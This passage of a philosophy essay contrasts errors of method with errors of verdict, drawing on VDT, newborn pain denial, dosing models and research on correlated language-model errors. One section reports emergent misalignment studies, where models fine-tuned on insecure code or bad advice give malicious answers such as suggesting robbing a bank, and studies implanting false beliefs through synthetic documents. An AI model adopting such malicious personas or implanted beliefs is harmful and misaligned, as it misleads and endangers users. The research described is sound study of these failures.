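*VDT*, an April Fools' joke about decision theory, takes fitting theories to verdicts as far as it can go. Under VDT, or "Vibe Decision Theory", you describe your situation to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and do whatever it rates as having the best vibes. The post goes through Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion, Bomb and several other puzzles, and finds fault with CDT, EDT and FDT in at least one case each. It reports that Claude gives the reasonable answer every time, though the prompts needed some work to stop it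 "refusing or being silly".

VDT would be a serious proposal if decision theory were only about matching intuitions. One commenter said it made an important point, because asking Claude is a well-defined theory that fits our intuitions better than the others and is merely less elegant. VDT is also a problem for the comparison with overfitting, because language models have an enormous number of adjustable parameters yet often do well on new cases. According to Greco, Williamson's answer is roughly that philosophers usually want to understand something, and such a model could predict well without helping them understand it. A perfect version of VDT could predict how people would feel about any mugging without showing whether they were right.

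Other commenters objected that people want a formal theory because they suspect their intuitions are sometimes wrong, and that Claude would only reinforce those intuitions without examining why anyone should hold them. Another expected Claude to fail on cases unlike the ones it had learned from, although someone replied that every other theory so far has the same problem. The commenters also disagreed about which answers were reasonable. At least one thought people should probably design AI systems to take the box with the bomb.

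Nobody proposes using VDT to make real decisions. But a philosopher who defends a theory by listing the cases it gets right should be able to say what the theory offers that VDT doesn't. DiGiovanni says some supporters of FDT defend it this way.

The first column of the table assumes that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be.

| | Valuing a utopia at more than a trillion lives | Choosing a cap because it lets you refuse | Keeping a theory whatever it implies about cases | Following VDT |
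|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise or rule? | Premise | Rule | Rule | Rule |
| Other verdicts that change | Those about tiny chances of vast gains | Any that rest on a premise chosen to suit a verdict | Any that the theory gets wrong | Any where the popular feeling is mistaken |
| Exposed by own standards? | Perhaps, by thinking about what makes a utopia good | Perhaps, if the cap has to keep moving | Only if the theory contradicts itself | Only if Claude gives conflicting answers |
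| Removed one verdict at a time? | Yes, if the person is consistent | No, the next theory will get the same treatment | No, the next strange case won't count either | No, the next answer will come from Claude too |

It may be hard to tell whether someone with a cap believes in it or has only fitted it to her refusal. To find out, we could ask her to write the number down before the mugger makes his next offer. Suppose he then brings a die with so few sides that her cap requires her to pay. If she pays, the number probably reflected what she thinks a utopia is worth. If she lowers the number instead, she was probably fitting it to her refusal.

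## The belief that newborns feel no pain

Unlike people who refuse a Pascal's mugging, doctors sometimes find out later that they were wrong. Into the 1980s, many newborns had surgery with little or no anaesthesia. Hardly any doctor would defend this now, but it is still hard to say what kind of mistake it was.

### What doctors did and why

Some anaesthetists gave babies only a muscle relaxant, which paralyses a patient without dulling pain. McGrath (2013), in *Why don’t we care about children’s pain?*, calls this standard care for open heart surgery on infants in the mid-1980s, even at many academic hospitals. Tyler (1988), in *Pain in the Neonate*, thought his fellow anaesthetists had mostly abandoned the practice on ethical grounds, but that some hospitals might still use it.

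He describes the "Liverpool technique", which adds oxygen and nitrous oxide, as a standard method for newborns. Nitrous oxide relieves pain but can't produce complete anaesthesia at normal pressure. About half of the adults given this combination could later recall events during the operation, such as conversations.

*Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1980s report on surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart. In that report, 77% of the newborns received a muscle relaxant either alone or with nitrous oxide. The figure combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how many babies received nothing for pain.

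Doctors argued that newborns feel no pain because their nerves lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals, and because their reactions are only reflexes. Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, trace the claim about reflexes to early studies, including one from 1943 in which babies pricked with a pin moved their whole bodies instead of pulling the limb away. Some doctors added that babies wouldn't remember the pain. Such denials were already old by the time of these operations. Fernández-Fontecha (2025), in *Infant Pain Denial*, follows them through psychology and paediatrics from 1890 to 1950.

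Doctors also feared the drugs. Halothane, a common anaesthetic gas, weakens the heart more in newborns than in older patients. According to The Conversation's *The mystery of how babies experience pain*, doctors didn't think babies were completely incapable of feeling pain, but they didn't know how much babies felt and thought the drugs might be too dangerous. Ronald Poland, who chaired a committee on newborns at the American Academy of Pediatrics, gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *Painkillers Recommended for Surgery on Premature Babies*. He said many doctors had withheld anaesthesia because they believed the parts of the brain that respond to pain were less developed in babies.

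Each account may be true of different doctors. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* mentions a late-1980s survey of children's anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland, in which 13% or fewer thought newborns felt no pain. But a trial published in 1987 may already have changed some of their minds.

### The fentanyl trial

*Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987) studied 16 premature babies who needed the blood-vessel operation. All received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid.

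The eight babies without fentanyl had a significantly larger stress response. They released more adrenaline and other stress hormones, and their blood sugar and lactate rose more. Urine tests two and three days after surgery showed that they were still breaking down more protein, which slows healing. They also had circulatory and metabolic complications, and Yuki and colleagues report that they needed more help with breathing.

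Each group had only eight babies, and the researchers claimed no more than that fentanyl "may be associated with an improved postoperative outcome". Larger trials had similar results. *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (Anand, Sippell and colleagues, 1988) describes a trial in which 36 newborns had nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, with or without halothane. Those who didn't have halothane had more complications, including irregular heartbeats and bleeding in the stomach. In a trial of newborns having heart surgery, fewer of those given deeper anaesthesia died. That group also had strong opioids for a day after the operation, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the anaesthesia during surgery.

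Tyler reports that the fentanyl trial led to a parliamentary investigation in Britain because critics alleged that the researchers had experimented on helpless infants. Several doctors wrote to the journal that the babies without fentanyl had received an inadequate anaesthetic. The researchers replied that this anaesthetic was a well-accepted technique and that they had compared it with an improved version.

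### The review and the new guidance

In a review first published in 1987, Anand and Hickey answered the older reasons one by one. In adults too, pain signals travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Missing myelin only slows a signal, and in a baby the signal has a shorter distance to go. When researchers pricked 124 healthy newborns in the leg, the babies drew in their limbs and grimaced or cried. In another study, 90% of circumcised babies behaved differently for more than 22 hours afterwards, compared with 16% of uncircumcised ones. These changes lasted too long to be a reflex. A similar study found no such changes in babies who had received a local anaesthetic.

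The review also weakened the argument that the drugs were dangerous, since it cites a 1981 paper that had shown opioid anaesthesia to be safe for premature babies. That paper recommended the anaesthesia because of "philosophic objections" to operating without it, and gave no physiological reason.

Anand and Hickey admit that none of their evidence shows whether newborns experience pain as older children and adults do. They conclude anyway that humane considerations should apply as strongly to babies as to anyone else in a similarly painful situation.

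In September 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended painkillers for surgery on premature babies. Public pressure was growing too. Jill Lawson had learned that her premature son Jeffrey had undergone open heart surgery without anaesthesia at a hospital in Washington. According to McGrath, Lawson wrote dozens of letters and received condescending replies until the *Washington Post* published her story. In *To know where we came from*, Andersen (2020) considers such personal stories as important as the research in changing what doctors did.

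### Three anaesthetists

Three hypothetical anaesthetists in 1980 all use the Liverpool technique on newborns. Dunn thinks newborns can't feel pain, which is a factual mistake. Evans thinks they can, but that pain matters little if the patient won't remember it. If she is wrong, her mistake is moral. Frost has no particular theory about newborns. He assumes that a patient isn't in pain until someone proves otherwise. If he is wrong to assume this, his mistake is one of method.

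The table shows whether each would give more pain relief in three situations.

| | Dunn | Evans | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn, after evidence that its pain pathways work | Yes | No | No, because this doesn't prove it feels anything |
| A newborn, after evidence that fentanyl improves recovery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An adult who can't respond | Yes | Only if the adult might remember | No |

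The fentanyl trial would change what all three do in the operating theatre, so we can't tell from the change in practice after 1987 which mistake doctors had been making. We can learn more from how they treat other patients who can't report pain.

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who became unresponsive for about five months at age 26 because of inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she wrote that having her mouth suctioned was frightening and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

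Others made this error too. In the podcast interview *Jonathan Birch on the edge cases of sentience and why they matter*, Birch discusses an influential 1994 report in which experts stated that patients in a vegetative state couldn't feel pain, because pain depends on parts of the brain that are inactive in them. Birch was shocked that the experts were so confident when there was barely a science of consciousness. *The fetal pain paradox* reports that doctors in the 1990s also thought fetuses of every age couldn't feel pain, and operated on them without anaesthesia.

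We would expect this pattern if many doctors reasoned like Frost, but also if they shared the factual belief that nobody can feel pain without a mature, working cortex (the brain's outer layer). Someone with that belief should change his mind about newborns when he learns that, as Anand and Hickey argued, their cortex works, but keep his view of vegetative patients. Frost would want more proof in both cases.

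A later example is harder to explain by beliefs about the cortex alone. In 2022 Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before 28 weeks, and that there was no basis for considering pain relief for it before an abortion in the first two trimesters. The first conclusion leaves pain possible, so the second also requires either a judgement that the drugs would do more harm than good or a rule that an unproven risk of pain doesn't count. Birch, who thinks the right to abortion rests on bodily autonomy and not on whether a fetus can feel, objects that the College claimed more certainty than the evidence allows.

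Some evidence also supports a moral diagnosis. Tyler says that newborns circumcised in the nursery usually got no anaesthetic, only distraction, while babies who went home and came back for the operation almost always got an anaesthetic. Dunn could say that their nerves had matured in the meantime, but a difference in custom between the two settings seems a likelier explanation. Tyler adds that doctors often managed adults' pain badly after surgery, so even patients who could speak didn't always get relief. *What Is Pain?* describes how nineteenth-century American doctors ranked people's sensitivity to pain by class, race and sex. Those patients could say that they were in pain, so something other than a lack of speech led their doctors to disbelieve them.

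### How much proof to ask for

Many real anaesthetists were probably unlike all three, because they thought that babies might feel pain and feared the drugs more. Whether that was reasonable depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a baby would feel the operation, H the harm of feeling it, and D the expected harm of the drug. Giving the drug is better if

p × H > D, or p > D/H

Suppose H is 20. If D is 2, a 10% chance of pain is enough to justify the drug. If D is 15, the chance has to be above 75%. If D is 25, a doctor should withhold the drug even if he is certain the baby will feel pain. So someone who in 1980 demanded strong evidence of pain may have had a sound method and a false belief about how dangerous the drugs were.

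The trials changed D. If babies recover better with fentanyl than without it, D is below zero, and a doctor should give it even if he thinks there is no chance they feel pain. So the trials could correct the treatment of newborns in surgery without changing Frost's standard of proof. Birch makes a similar point about fetal surgery. People will go on disagreeing about when a fetus begins to feel, but they can agree to control its stress response, which might otherwise set off premature labour.

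Birch suspects that the doctors also weighed the risks badly, worrying about the dangers of anaesthesia, as their job required, but neglecting the dangers of operating without it. In the formula, they would have considered only D. Frost's error is instead to ask for the same proof whatever the values of D and H, so he would demand as much evidence before using a harmless remedy as before using a dangerous one. Circumcision is a good test, because Tyler considered local anaesthetics for it safe and readily available. Doctors seldom used them, which fits Frost's rule, although Tyler's explanation is that nobody had taught them how.

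In philosophy of science, *inductive risk* is the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Birch thinks experts who declare a patient incapable of pain have implicitly weighed these harms, even if they believe they are only reporting the science.

He proposes a lower standard than proof. We should treat a being as a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it can have good or bad experiences, and is rich enough to help us identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. We should then ask which precautions are proportionate. For unresponsive patients like Bainbridge, he would have doctors interpret every sign of pain as they would in a conscious patient, and relieve it. For fetuses, he would start considering precautions at the earliest age for which there is credible scientific evidence of possible sentience, currently about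 12 weeks.

One objection, made in a commentary on a BMJ blog, is that precaution works only when failing to act would clearly do more harm than acting. Pain relief has its own risks, and in fetal surgery the extra steps may endanger the woman. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates*, a 2026 study, found that premature babies on ventilators who received fentanyl had worse breathing outcomes, though a study of this kind can't show that the drug was the cause. Birch can accept these points because his standard doesn't require doctors to give a drug whenever pain is possible. But he leaves the hardest part, deciding what is proportionate, to panels of citizens, who may disagree.

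### Putting the four questions to the three anaesthetists

Some later guidance changed the standard itself. O&G Magazine quotes a note by the International Association for the Study of Pain that a person who can't communicate verbally may still be in pain and need relief. Yet in 2016, according to CTV News' *Newborns experience too much pain during procedures, pediatrics group says*, the American Academy of Pediatrics was still warning about the pain of routine procedures. In the survey of newborn units in Nigeria that mentioned the earlier British one, all the staff agreed that newborns feel pain, but fewer than 20% of the doctors recognised that drawing blood from a vein or suctioning a baby's airway is painful. People who have corrected a general belief may still have to correct their judgments about particular procedures one at a time.

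| | Dunn: newborns can't feel pain | Evans: forgotten pain matters little | Frost: no pain until someone proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise or rule? | Premise | Premise | Rule |
| Other verdicts that change | Those about newborns | Those about anyone who won't remember | Those about anyone who can't report pain |
| Exposed by own standards? | Yes, by studies of nerves and behaviour | Perhaps, if she wouldn't operate on a conscious adult who would forget it | Sometimes, when a patient recovers and describes the pain |
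| Removed one verdict at a time? | Yes | Yes, if she is consistent | No, he will want proof for the next kind of patient |

Frost could accept Bainbridge's testimony and still assume that the next unresponsive patient feels nothing. A better way to challenge him is to ask about patients who can talk. When a man with a broken leg says it hurts, Frost gives him morphine, although nobody has proved that the man feels anything. Frost already accepts less than proof from adults, so he needs a reason to demand more from a baby who screams when someone pricks her heel.

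## Why errors of method spread and errors of verdict tend to stay local

Dunn's mistake affects only newborns, while Frost's affects every patient who can't report pain. More generally, a bad method often keeps producing new mistakes, while a false verdict is only one. We can explain this pattern with a simple model, but some false beliefs do more damage than most bad rules.

### A method as a function

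We can think of a method as a function that takes a case and returns a verdict. Suppose a hospital weighs children in pounds, and a pharmacist works out each dose like this:

dose = (weight in pounds ÷ 2.2) × dose per kilogram of the drug

A 44-pound child weighs 20 kilograms, so if the drug's dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, she needs 300 milligrams. If the pharmacist writes 200 by accident, this child gets the wrong dose, but the next child's dose will still be right. If he believes he should convert pounds to kilograms by dividing by 2 instead of 2.2, he gives this child 330 milligrams and every other child 10% too much. If he has the wrong figure for one drug, every child who takes that drug gets the wrong dose.

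A fault in one part of the function can affect every case that uses that part. In this model, the conversion and the figure for the drug differ only in how many cases use them, even though the conversion looks like a rule and the figure looks like a premise.

### Two ways to make fifty mistakes

Gray and Hale are pharmacists who each calculate 1,000 doses. Gray knows the right method but slips 5% of the time, and one slip doesn't make another more likely. Hale never slips, but there is a 5% chance that she learned the wrong conversion, in which case all her doses are wrong. Each of them can expect 50 errors. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of errors typically falls from 50, is very different:

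Gray: √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7

Hale: 1,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 218

Gray will almost certainly make between 30 and 70 errors. Hale will make either none or 1,000.

Most people are somewhere in between. Suppose a method has several separate parts, each handling an equal share of the 1,000 questions and each with its own 5% chance of being faulty.

| Separate parts | Questions per part | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance of no errors |
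|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Hale) | 1,000 | 50 | 218 | 95% |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 69 | 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 22 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 (like Gray) | 1 | 50 | 7 | Almost zero |

The expected number of errors is the same in every row, so a reasoner whose method may be faulty doesn't necessarily make more mistakes on average than one who makes isolated slips. But her mistakes come in groups, which are larger when more questions depend on each part of her method.

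### Why more verdicts don't average out a shared fault

People often deal with unreliable verdicts by collecting more of them. Suppose 100 surveyors measure the same field, and each is typically off by 10 metres. If their errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the average will typically be off by only 1 metre.

Now suppose the surveyors bought their tapes from the same factory, which may have made them all slightly too long or too short. Each surveyor's error then has a part that everyone shares and a part of his own. Write σ² for the variance of one measurement (the square of its standard deviation) and ρ for the correlation between any two surveyors' errors. If we add up n measurements, the total has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

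(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, this is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ρ is 0.25, the variance for 100 surveyors is (100/100) × (1 + 99 × 0.25) = 25.75, so the average is typically off by about 5 metres. A million surveyors would do hardly any better, because averaging removes their own errors but not the error in the tapes, which keeps the variance from falling below ρσ², or 25 here.

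We can also work out how many independent measurements would be as good as n correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.25, the 100 surveyors provide less information than four independent ones would. The same applies to a philosopher who supports a theory with her intuitions about 100 cases. If those intuitions all come from one rule of thumb, as Williamson suspects many such intuitions do, the hundredth adds almost nothing to the first few.

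### Language models that share their mistakes

Developers often try to make AI systems more reliable by combining several answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. When they asked one model the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered around a value that was usually wrong. This shared error accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors (ρ = 0.906), which makes 30 answers worth only 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas it would have fallen by 74–79% if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth. When copies of a model debated their answers, the answers moved much closer together, but the shared error didn't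 shrink.

All 15 models had at least one general bad habit, which was to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, skewing their answers towards a million. But this trend explained only about 17% of the typical model's shared error. False beliefs about particular quantities, mistakes in the answer key, or habits that nobody has identified could account for much of the rest. So when many answers to one question are wrong in the same way, we can't conclude that the method is at fault, because a shared source of false information could produce the same agreement.

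Voting works differently from averaging. As *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out, the right answer can win even if most voters are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. If 40% of voters choose the right answer and the rest divide equally among six wrong ones, each wrong answer gets 10%. But if the other 60% all choose the same wrong answer, adding more voters who split the same way makes that answer more certain to win.

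Different language models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, whereas models picking wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. Among 349 models on another test, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Such agreement also distorts grading, because a model that marks another's work against its own answers counts their shared mistakes as correct.

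Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer was. Agreement among their 38 models still exceeded chance. It was lower for pairs whose writing had less in common, measured by how much space a program saved by compressing their texts together rather than separately.

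The test can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, though, and most of the questions that all the models failed had a correct key.

Shared errors also limit what people gain by consulting several models. In a test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer to 98% of the questions, but a majority vote was right only 84% of the time, less often than the best single model (91%). According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent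 forecasters. However, even faultless forecasters would share some errors. If an event with a 10% chance happens, everyone who correctly said 10% will be far off in the same direction.

These results matter for philosophical questions, where we can't check answers against a key. All seven AI systems in the survey described earlier took one box in Newcomb's problem. If their errors about decision theory were as closely correlated as those forecasting errors, their agreement would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent opinions.

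### False beliefs that spread and bad rules that don't

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) defines the *severity* of a change to one fact as the number of other facts that would have to change with it. Someone who came to believe that Rome was in France would also have to change her mind about which country the Colosseum is in and what language people speak in Rome. A mistake about who the musician Prince's siblings were would affect few of her other beliefs. Both are ordinary factual mistakes, but she draws many more conclusions from where Rome is, and utilitarianism, a moral premise, has an even wider reach.

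A faulty rule may do almost no harm. Suppose a man thinks that every year divisible by four is a leap year. Years divisible by 100 but not by 400, such as 1900 and 2100, are not leap years, so his rule gives a wrong answer three times in 400 years. If he was born in 1950 and never works out dates from before 1901, he may use the rule all his life without a mistake.

Two faults can also cancel out. Suppose Hale divides by 2 instead of 2.2, and the hospital's scale shows 40 pounds for a child who weighs 44. She gets 20 kilograms, which is correct. If the scale is wrong by the same proportion for everyone, all 1,000 of her doses will be right even though both faults affect every one. If an engineer then repairs the scale but nobody corrects Hale's conversion, every child will get a dose that is 10% too high.

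So we can't define an error of method as one that spreads. How many verdicts an error spoils depends on how many inferences use the faulty premise or rule, and on how often the fault changes the result. Errors in rules tend to spread further because we can apply the same rule to many subjects, while most premises are about one thing. For example, modus ponens applies to any subject, but a premise about the dose of a painkiller matters only to people who take or prescribe it.

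Spread is still useful evidence of an error of method. If someone makes the same kind of mistake about diseases, investments and court cases, and no single false belief would explain all three, she is probably reasoning by a bad rule. If a single false belief would explain them, we have to find out whether she would stop making the mistakes once she gave it up.

### False facts in language models

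Researchers can study how a false belief spreads by training language models on a false statement and then testing what else changes.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons, the models then favoured the false capital over the true one at least 95.8% of the time. In a second test, a simple program picked a country's capital from eight cities using a model's answers to seven questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after the false training than after matching truthful training. The program could correct for one wrong answer, which hid some of the effect. But even on single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest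 model favoured the false side only 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% after truthful training.

The false facts also caused other mistakes. For one model, the program's accuracy fell by 26 points, although it picked the false capital only 10 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, together they may point to a third city. Training the models on the truth restored their direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

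Other false beliefs spread much further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave it tasks that depended on the claim only indirectly, such as writing software for an oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. The model often used the false temperature in its reasoning. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of the claim, perhaps because they also showed its consequences.

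When the researchers instead altered the model's parameters directly, the false claims mostly did not spread. *SUIT* (2025) reports a similar result for three fact-editing methods. In a test of 100 edits, the models correctly answered questions about the logical consequences only 19–26% of the time. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that changes also tend to spread between facts that a model stores in similar parameters, even when the facts are logically unrelated. To predict how far an error will spread in such a system, we would need to know how its answers are logically related and which parts of the system they share.

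### When training on bad answers changes a model broadly

Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 answers to programming requests, all containing insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect after training models on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When someone needed money quickly, one model they had trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

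Training a model on bad advice about cars can also change its answers to other questions, because training adjusts parameters that the model uses for both. In the terms introduced earlier, the individual wrong verdicts change the function, much as training on 32 dilemmas changed Kimi's general views about decision theory. Even when Wang's team mixed good answers with bad ones, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad.

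The effect is broad but uneven. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a model trained on wrong career advice. It gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, and less often to questions about everyday relationships or its view of the world. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar prompts were to the training data. The less similar a prompt was, the less malicious the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

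Researchers disagree about why the effects of the training spread. Wang's team found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o associated with villainous or sarcastic characters. Strengthening these patterns made the original model misaligned, and weakening them made the trained models behave better. The team suggests that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who would also give bad answers about other things.

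*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) further supports this explanation. Removing a small set of internal patterns throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random patterns made no difference. Li and colleagues object that telling a model to play an evil character has a different effect, because its malice then doesn't decline as prompts become less like any training data. They also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment can differ considerably between models trained on advice and models trained on code. These results are compatible if training strengthens a general pattern that has more influence on prompts resembling the training data.

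Wrong verdicts also clearly spread much further in some trained models than in others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. On their scale, 0 means training didn't change a model's behaviour and 1 means it became as bad as possible. The average effect ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. The most affected model also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have come from incompetence. The least affected one has an unusual design, and the training method may not have reached much of it.

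This makes the last of the four questions, whether correcting verdicts one at a time would remove an error, harder to apply to AI systems. When Wang's team trained the model that had learned from insecure code on just 120 examples of secure code, its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though the original bad examples weren't about health. The corrections were also training examples, so they could change the function just as the bad examples had. Similarly, a pharmacist might work out that his conversion was wrong after seeing the right doses for 120 children. But such a repair may be incomplete. Domingues and colleagues mention experiments in which models passed the usual tests after treatment but still gave misaligned answers when something in the prompt triggered them.

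## How the two kinds of error are detected and corrected

A pharmacist who has learned a wrong conversion can learn from correct doses only if someone else knows them, and colleagues who learned the same conversion can't help. In philosophy, people often disagree about who has the correct answers, so it is harder to find someone who could show a reasoner that her method is bad. Her own judgement is not much help either, because she will usually use the method to judge it.

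### Why a method tends to approve of itself

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis considers someone choosing an inductive method, a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly she believes things. She wants the most accurate method, but she can't measure accuracy without already knowing the answers. She has to estimate it, and for that she needs an inductive method. Lewis compares her to a shopper deciding which consumer magazine to trust when each magazine publishes its own ranking of consumer magazines.

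Lewis calls a method *immodest* if someone who used it to estimate accuracy would rate it at least as highly as any rival. To see how this can happen, suppose we score weather forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the reported probability and the truth, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is 70% sure of rain can work out the score she should expect from different reports:

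Report 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Report 0.5: 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25

Report 0.9: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

For any report r, she expects a score of 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², so every report except her own opinion looks worse to her. The same is true of colleagues with other opinions:

| | Expected score if 50% sure of rain | If 70% sure | If 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 0.5 | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
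| Report 0.7 | 0.29 | **0.21** | 0.13 |
| Report 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.25 | **0.09** |

Each forecaster expects to do best by reporting what she already thinks. If it rains on 90% of the days when a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7, her Brier score for those days will average 0.13. That is better than the 0.21 she expected, so she may be pleased with her record and never find out that a colleague averaged 0.09.

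This result depends on the scoring rule. If we used the plain difference instead of its square, a forecaster who is 70% sure of rain would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1. Statisticians like the Brier score partly because it rewards people for reporting what they think.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, doubt that we can measure accuracy this way unless someone's preferences determine what counts. Suppose one claim about mechanics and another about genetics are both true. Bill gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and Carole gives them 0.4 and 0.61. Carole's squared errors add up to 0.51 and Bill's to 0.52, so she does slightly better. But if mechanics counts double, Bill does better, with 0.68 against 0.87. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that the aim of believing truths and avoiding errors doesn't tell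 us how much each subject should count, so Bill's and Carole's accuracy may not be comparable.

The objection is more serious when we compare whole methods than when we judge a single forecast, although someone still has to choose how to score the forecast. One method may do better in physics and another in ethics, and people who disagree about method may also disagree about which subject matters more.

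Self-approval is weak evidence even if we can measure accuracy. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who asked her crystal ball whether crystal gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes". Ames defended his rule of inference in much the same way. But a method that doesn't approve of itself has a serious problem. If a magazine recommends a competitor over itself, a reader who trusts it completely should stop relying on it. Lewis concludes that immodesty, or self-approval, is necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

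Lewis then applied the test to Carnap's formulas, in which λ sets how slowly a reasoner learns. Using a measure of accuracy from Carnap, he proved that exactly one value of λ is immodest on any given evidence. But if a reasoner has seen no balls, or only balls of one colour, that value is zero, which leaves her certain of the next ball's colour after a single draw. He thought this plainly unreasonable, but he blamed the measure of accuracy and kept the requirement of immodesty.

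Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, describes Stephen Spielman's remedy, which is to ignore how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. With this change, every value of λ is immodest on any evidence, so the test that had excluded all the methods but one now excludes none. A reasoner with a λ of one million can approve of her method just as consistently as one with a λ of 2.

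### Checking verdicts when the checker shares the fault

Gray, the pharmacist who knows the right method but miscalculates 5% of doses, is easy to catch. If an auditor picks 60 of Gray's doses at random and recalculates them correctly, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

Suppose Hale, who never slips, learned to divide by 2 instead of 2.2. An auditor who divides by 2.2 needs to check only one dose to find the error. But an auditor who also divides by 2 will agree with all 60 doses he checks, and would agree with the other 940 too.

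How much should a clean audit reassure the hospital? Before the audit, there was a 5% chance that Hale had learned the wrong conversion. The answer depends on how likely the auditor is to share her mistake if she has made one:

| Chance that the auditor shares the mistake | Chance that Hale is wrong after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 5% |

The audit in the last row was a waste of time. Checking more doses wouldn't improve any of these figures, but a second auditor from a different pharmacy school might.

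Random checks can miss a bad rule even when the auditor knows the right one. The man with the faulty leap-year rule is wrong about three years in 400, so testing him on 60 random years has only about a 36% chance of finding a mistake. Anyone who knows the correct rule can find one immediately by asking him about 1900.

Cases where rival methods give different answers are therefore better tests of a method. Philosophers already look for such cases. In Newcomb's problem, for example, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) recommend different choices, but we have no independent way to check which choice is correct.

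### What can still expose a bad method

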